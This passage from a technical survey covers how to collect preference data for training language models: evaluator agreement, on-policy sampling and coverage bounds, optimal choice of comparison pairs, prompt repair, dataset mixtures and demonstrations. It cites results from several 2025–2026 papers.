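Wen and colleagues' programming task suggests that errors are far from independent. One evaluator's verdict had a correlation of 0.49 with the program's actual correctness, but 0.63 with another evaluator's verdict. If the evaluators had shared nothing except some insight into the truth, the second figure would be about 0.49², or 0.24. They probably checked the same easy cases and missed the same hard ones. For the average verdict of k such evaluators, the correlation with the truth is

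$$\frac{0.49}{\sqrt{0.63+0.37/k}}$$

This gives a correlation of 0.58 for five evaluators and never more than 0.62, however many are added. A single expert with a correlation of 0.7 would be more useful than any number of these evaluators. High agreement between evaluators is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different skill, so their data do not show how many experts reach 0.7. The data suggest that time matters, however. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in the reading task, whereas the evaluators had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, far too little time to read them. Paying ordinary raters to spend longer may sometimes work as well as hiring experts.

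Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If a short answer wins 60% of comparisons, everyone may slightly prefer it, everyone may strongly prefer it but choose wrongly 40% of the time, or 60% of people may want short answers and 40% long ones. Asking the same people again helps to identify the last case, because people with settled preferences repeat their choices. A method like R³M may treat a small group's labels as mistakes, for example if one rater in ten needs short answers because reading is difficult for them. Bukharin and colleagues mention the alternative of learning a mixture of reward models for people with different preferences.

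But people also repeat their biases. One reasonable way to identify a mistake is to ask whether raters would withdraw a choice after seeing what they had missed, such as a hidden error message or a failed test. This works well for facts but less well for values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side, so someone would still have to decide which of their two opinions a machine should learn from.

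## Choosing which data to collect

Raters' time is expensive, but a language model can write thousands of extra responses cheaply. Before anyone labels anything, a collector can therefore choose the prompts, the model that writes the responses, and the pairs that raters see. They can also collect more data once training has changed the model.

### Fresh responses after each update

A fixed dataset often contains responses from the reference model. *On-policy data* come from the current version of the model, so the collector must generate and label new responses after each update. In DAgger, an expert similarly labels the states a learner has reached, but raters of on-policy responses only compare them and need not supply a better one.

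*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Training on a large enough batch brings the model closer to the target policy, which is the best policy under the KL penalty. The updated model's responses then cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative. The paper calls this the *coverage improvement principle*.

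Their policies multiply the reference model's probabilities by exp(θ·φ(x,y)), where φ is a vector of known features and θ holds the weights to be learned. They measure coverage by how much the features vary. The coefficient C is the smallest number for which the target policy's variance, in every direction of feature space, is at most C times that of the policy that wrote the data. Let C(r) be the worst value of C for any policy whose weights lie within distance r of the target's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, training on n comparisons from such a policy gives a new distance of about

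$$r_{\text{new}}=\sqrt{\frac{C(r)}{n}}$$

C(r) is at most e^(2r), so it approaches 1 as the model nears the target. If it equals e^(2r) and the reference model starts at a distance of 3, three batches of 1,000 comparisons have this effect:

| Batch | Distance before | C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 0.034 |

Using all 3,000 comparisons on the reference model's responses would leave a distance of 0.37. Reducing it to 0.034 that way would take about 360,000. But if comparisons are collected in batches of fewer than 45, the formula does not guarantee that even the first update helps.

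If R is the largest distance allowed at the start and ε the distance tolerated at the end, the numbers of comparisons needed are of the order

$$\text{fixed data: }\ \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^{2}}\qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: }\ \max\Big(\frac{R^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}},\;C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

With on-policy data, the coverage coefficient is multiplied only by a logarithm of the accuracy ε. An inverse-square term remains, but it no longer contains the coverage coefficient. For R = 10 and C(R) = 22,000, tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of comparisons needed from 2.2 million to 220 million with fixed data, and from about 100,000 to 1 million with on-policy data.

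The figure for fixed data is a worst-case lower bound that holds for any learning method. Kim and colleagues prove it using a reference model that gives one response nearly all the time and a target policy that spreads its probability almost evenly over many. A response that the reference model gives with probability q appears in only a fraction of about 2q of the pairs, so most labels give no information about it. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage matters instead.

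The upper bound for on-policy data needs more assumptions. The target must belong to the class of policies being trained, its responses must vary in every feature direction, and the coverage coefficient must not grow too irregularly with distance. The labels must also follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. Kim and colleagues note that otherwise the model converges to the raters' preferences, including any shared bias.

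Based on their theory, Kim and colleagues also suggest collecting labels in large batches at the start and the end, with smaller ones in between. In the example above, halving the distance takes about 180 comparisons at a distance of 3, because coverage is poor. It takes only 30 at a distance of 1, but 490 at a distance of 0.1, where the remaining error is small and hard to measure.

#### How much it helps in practice

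Kim and colleagues first trained a small Pythia model to write summaries, with a reward model in place of human raters. On-policy DPO improved steadily over five rounds. DPO on the first round's data levelled off or got worse after one pass. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on chat prompts and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
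| Fixed data, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy, three rounds | 45.4% |

In these experiments, the on-policy models received new labels in every round, so by the end they had been trained on three to five times as many labelled pairs as the models given fixed data. That is reasonable when a program does the labelling, but a collector who pays people would want to know how fixed data perform with the same number of labels, which these experiments did not test. On-policy and fixed-data training gave similar results on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

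Researchers had reported an advantage for on-policy data before there was a good theory of it. *CroCo* (2026) cites 2024 work by Tajwar and colleagues for this finding and tests it more directly by training EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs written by another model, aya-3B, with everything else kept the same. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses had helped in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the data rather than to the data's quality. However, the delta-learning experiments showed that a model can learn a great deal from other models' responses when the two responses in each pair differ clearly in quality.

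Fixed data also look better if only the top-ranked response matters. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that the expected loss then shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so about log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reduce it to ε. Suppose response a is better than b by 1 and wins 73% of comparisons. After 100 comparisons, the chance that b has won the majority is below 1 in 40,000, although the size of the gap is still quite uncertain. The proof assumes that the best response beats all others by a fixed margin. The rate also depends on a constant that can be tiny if the reference model rarely gives the best response.

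### Responses the model almost never gives

On-policy sampling provides feedback only on responses that the model produces. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct proof, raters will probably never see it, so training cannot reinforce it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) concludes that online preference training alone cannot overcome this limit.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs: the number of responses that someone must judge and the number that a computer must generate. For rewards between 0 and R, online DPO may need at least as many judgements as the concentrability coefficient of the target policy, with the reference model as the source of the data, up to a limit of e^(R/β):

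$$\min\Big(\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\;e^{R/\beta}\Big)$$

An *exploration bonus*, which rewards the model for trying responses whose value is uncertain, can remove this requirement. The XPO algorithm adds one to DPO, and the number of judgements it needs depends on the number of features and the tolerated loss, but not on the reference model's coverage. However, nobody knows how to optimize XPO's objective efficiently, even for simple policies.

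Foster and colleagues prove that coverage still limits computation, because any algorithm that learns about the model by sampling from it must draw at least as many samples as the formula gives. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of judgements low by using extra samples from the reference model to narrow the search. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the concentrability coefficient. If a good answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, a computer may have to generate tens of thousands of responses, but people need to read only a few of them.

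Under further assumptions, exploring step by step takes less computation. Suppose an answer consists of 20 choices and the model makes each one correctly half the time. The model then has about a one in a million chance of getting the complete answer right, but the right choice at each step is easy to find. Foster and colleagues show that the computation needed can then depend on coverage of individual steps rather than complete answers, provided there is a way to judge partial answers.

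#### Measuring what a base model can reach

Since sampling starts from an existing model, it helps to know which good responses that model can produce at all. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the *coverage profile* of a model π̂ for a target distribution π:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\Big]$$

The coverage profile is the share of the target's responses that the model gives at most 1/N times as often as the target does. A lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling to succeed, where best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

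The base model with the lowest prediction loss, the usual measure, is not always the best one to collect responses from. Suppose 1% of the target's responses use a method that the model never uses, while the model gives all the others at about the right rate. The KL divergence from the target to the model is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.01, and repeated sampling will find a good answer almost every time. Conversely, in an experiment on reasoning about graphs, the KL divergence improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse.

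Bonuses can also push a model beyond its usual responses during reinforcement learning. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes a bonus from the model's internal representations of its responses. Training with this bonus led to responses that were less likely under the base model than those from training without it. Random text is also unlikely under the base model, however, so a collector still needs to check whether the new responses are good.

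### Selecting the most informative pairs

*Optimal design* is an older branch of statistics that chooses measurements for what they will reveal. Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses and p the chance that a rater prefers the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing them adds

$$p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$$

to an *information matrix*. The inverse of that matrix gives the approximate variance of the estimated weights.

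Suppose only two features affect an answer's reward, whether it cites sources and whether it includes a worked example. Both effects are small, so p is close to one half. A collector has 100 comparisons to spend:

| Comparisons | Standard error, sources | Standard error, example |
|---|---|---|
| 90 differ only in sources, 10 only in the example | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 50 differ only in sources, 50 only in the example | 0.28 | 0.28 |
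| 100 of both features against neither | cannot be separated | cannot be separated |
| 50 of both against neither, 50 of sources only against example only | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the third design, raters see answers with and without each feature, but the comparisons measure only the sum of the two effects. The last design is twice as efficient as the second because every comparison gives information about both features. The second would need 200 labels to match its precision.

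Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, apply this idea to DPO. The collector generates a larger pool of responses to each prompt before requesting labels. Ten responses give 45 possible pairs, and the method selects pairs across all prompts together, giving priority to the directions in feature space that matter most for the final policy. They prove upper and lower bounds that depend on the choice of pairs through the same information matrix, so minimizing the bound is a sensible way to allocate the labeling budget. Their designs needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb in simulations and in tests on film reviews and dialogue. Because the pool comes from the reference model, the method cannot select a response that this model did not generate.

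#### A sampler with two rounds

Kim and colleagues combine optimal design with on-policy data:

1. Before training, compute a fixed distribution over prompts and responses that keeps the variance of the estimated reward low even for the least well-measured response.
2. Draw half of the first batch from the reference model and half from this distribution. Collect labels and train.
3. Draw half of the second batch from the updated model and half from the same distribution. Collect labels and train again.

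The designed half of the first batch makes the first update accurate enough everywhere for the updated model to cover the target well. The second batch then improves accuracy on the responses the target produces. With d features, each batch needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, which does not depend on the coverage coefficient.

The design requires someone to know the relevant features in advance and solve an optimization problem for every prompt. It may also require responses that the model would almost never write, so people or other models might have to supply them. Kim and colleagues' experiments on summaries and chat did not test this sampler.

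#### When random pairs are good enough

*Active* methods choose new pairs during training. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes several rules for doing this, such as asking about the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. It keeps the language model frozen when comparing the rules, so only a linear reward function changes.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests an active method while training whole models with online DPO. The method selects the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, it barely improved the win rate over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from a capable model are already varied enough for random selection to work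 well.

The method may also have been a poor choice. If the implied rewards are right, the label for a pair with a large reward difference is predictable. At a difference of 5, the label's variance, p(1−p), is about 38 times smaller than for a pair with equal rewards, so the comparison is less informative unless the responses also differ much more in their features. The result is therefore weak evidence against designs like that of Han and colleagues.

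Active selection did help where training was fragile. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless, with a safety model as the judge, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points. The standard deviation between runs was 15.9, so some of them had evidently collapsed. With active selection, the score hardly changed.

### Prompts and mixtures

No choice of responses can make up for missing kinds of prompts. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out that most leading companies do not disclose their preference pairs, so it is hard to say how they choose their data. Open projects disclose more. As described earlier, the Olmo 3 developers deliberately added responses from weak models, and the Rufus-Air recipe scores new responses from the model in training.

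Djuhera and colleagues examined five public DPO datasets. In four of them, an independent reward model's scores matched the recorded preference for only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches are not labelling errors, since the Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement when two responses are close in quality.

They then built a new mixture from the five datasets. The first version kept only pairs with well-written prompts and a chosen response that the reward model also preferred and scored reasonably highly. It had about the same average score as the best existing dataset, TuluDPO, on a Llama model but did worse on programming and on following instructions. Djuhera and colleagues suspected that the filter had removed useful kinds of tasks, so they put some back:

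| Training data | Pairs | Llama 8B average | Qwen 7B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Filtered mixture | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and programming | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With more questions for information and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Adding the last 3,000 pairs raised scores on nearly every benchmark, although their prompts were of only average quality. Strict quality filters can evidently remove coverage that a model needs. The gain is surprisingly large for 1.6% of the data, and it would be good to see it replicated. The final mixture was also the best of those tested on six other models.

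#### Repairing weak prompts

A collector can also rewrite a bad prompt instead of discarding it. A bad prompt might ask for a summary but omit the text, which leaves raters with nothing useful to compare. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) found that better prompts raise the quality of both a model's best and worst responses.

Their method generates two responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. If the lower score is too low, GPT-4o criticizes the prompt for faults such as vagueness or missing information and revises it. The model then answers again. After DPO on 32,000 prompts, a Llama 8B model had these length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

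| Prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.9% |
| Weak prompts removed | 9.0% |
| Weak prompts revised | 18.8% |

With a Mistral model, revision raised the rate only from 13.0% to 14.6%. The results were also mixed when the model kept generating new data during training. In one such setting, revision raised the AlpacaEval rate by 0.7 points but lowered the win rate on another benchmark by 2.7 points.

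In a human evaluation, 11.6% of the revised prompts did not keep the original purpose. Real users will also keep sending vague prompts, so a collector who repairs every vague prompt in the dataset may end up with too few examples of how to handle vagueness, for instance by asking a clarifying question.

#### Quality and diversity together

*Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of quality and diversity separately. It used demonstrations for models that answer questions about images, not human comparisons. It selected 10% of a dataset using up to three signals: how strongly an example affects the model in one training step, how highly another model rates it, and how much it differs from the examples already selected. A score of 100 means the model trained on the selected examples did as well as one trained on the whole dataset.

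| Selection by | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 95.30 |
| Training effect | 92.33 |
| Training effect and quality | 93.25 |
| Training effect and diversity | 99.26 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
| All three | 102.63 |

Selecting examples by training effect alone did worse than selecting them at random. Sun and colleagues think that examples with a strong training effect tend to be easy and similar to one another. Differences of a point or two may be noise, since random selection scored 95.3 with 10% of the data but only 93.8 with 15%. Adding diversity as a criterion raised the score by about 7 points, which is a much larger difference.

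### Demonstrations before comparisons

If a model almost never gives a good response, the simplest remedy may be to demonstrate one. Suppose the model gives a useful kind of answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A batch of 1,000 response pairs has only an 18% chance of containing such an answer. If supervised training on a few demonstrations raises the probability to 1 in 100, the batch will contain about 20, and raters can start to say which are best.

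*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) analyses this sequence for tasks with many steps. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first clones an expert from demonstrations and estimates how the environment responds to actions. It then defines a set of policies that behave similarly to the clone, with a radius large enough that the set includes the expert's policy with high probability. This radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations. Finally, it asks people to compare attempts by pairs of policies from the set, choosing the pairs whose difference in value is most uncertain.

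Over T comparisons, the total loss relative to the best policy is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{T\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

where γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any part of the task. With T = 1,000 and γ_min = 0.01, raising the number of demonstrations from 100 to 10,000 lowers this figure from about 81 to 13, ignoring constants. In simulated tasks, BRIDGE lost less than either cloning or preference learning alone.

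The guarantee assumes that the expert is optimal. If the demonstrator always grips cups by the rim, more demonstrations shrink the set of policies and eventually exclude every policy that uses the handle. Raters who prefer the handle could then no longer correct the mistake, because the algorithm would never show them a handle grip. With imperfect demonstrators, a collector would need to keep the set larger than Macuglia and colleagues' formula gives.

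Bad demonstrations can also save raters time if the learner treats them as bad. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 50,000 steps of random behaviour and gave every step the lowest possible reward. Before collecting any comparisons, they trained the reward model on these steps and let the robot practise briefly so that raters would see new behaviour. Without this start, raters spend many of their first comparisons on attempts that are all useless.

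This significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments with simulated robots and never made it significantly worse. Those experiments used simulated raters who judged by the true reward, but Muslimani and Taylor also ran a successful study with 16 people. The method relies on almost all of the recorded behaviour being bad. If failed attempts contain useful steps, giving those steps the lowest reward would teach the model to avoid them until raters' comparisons corrected it.
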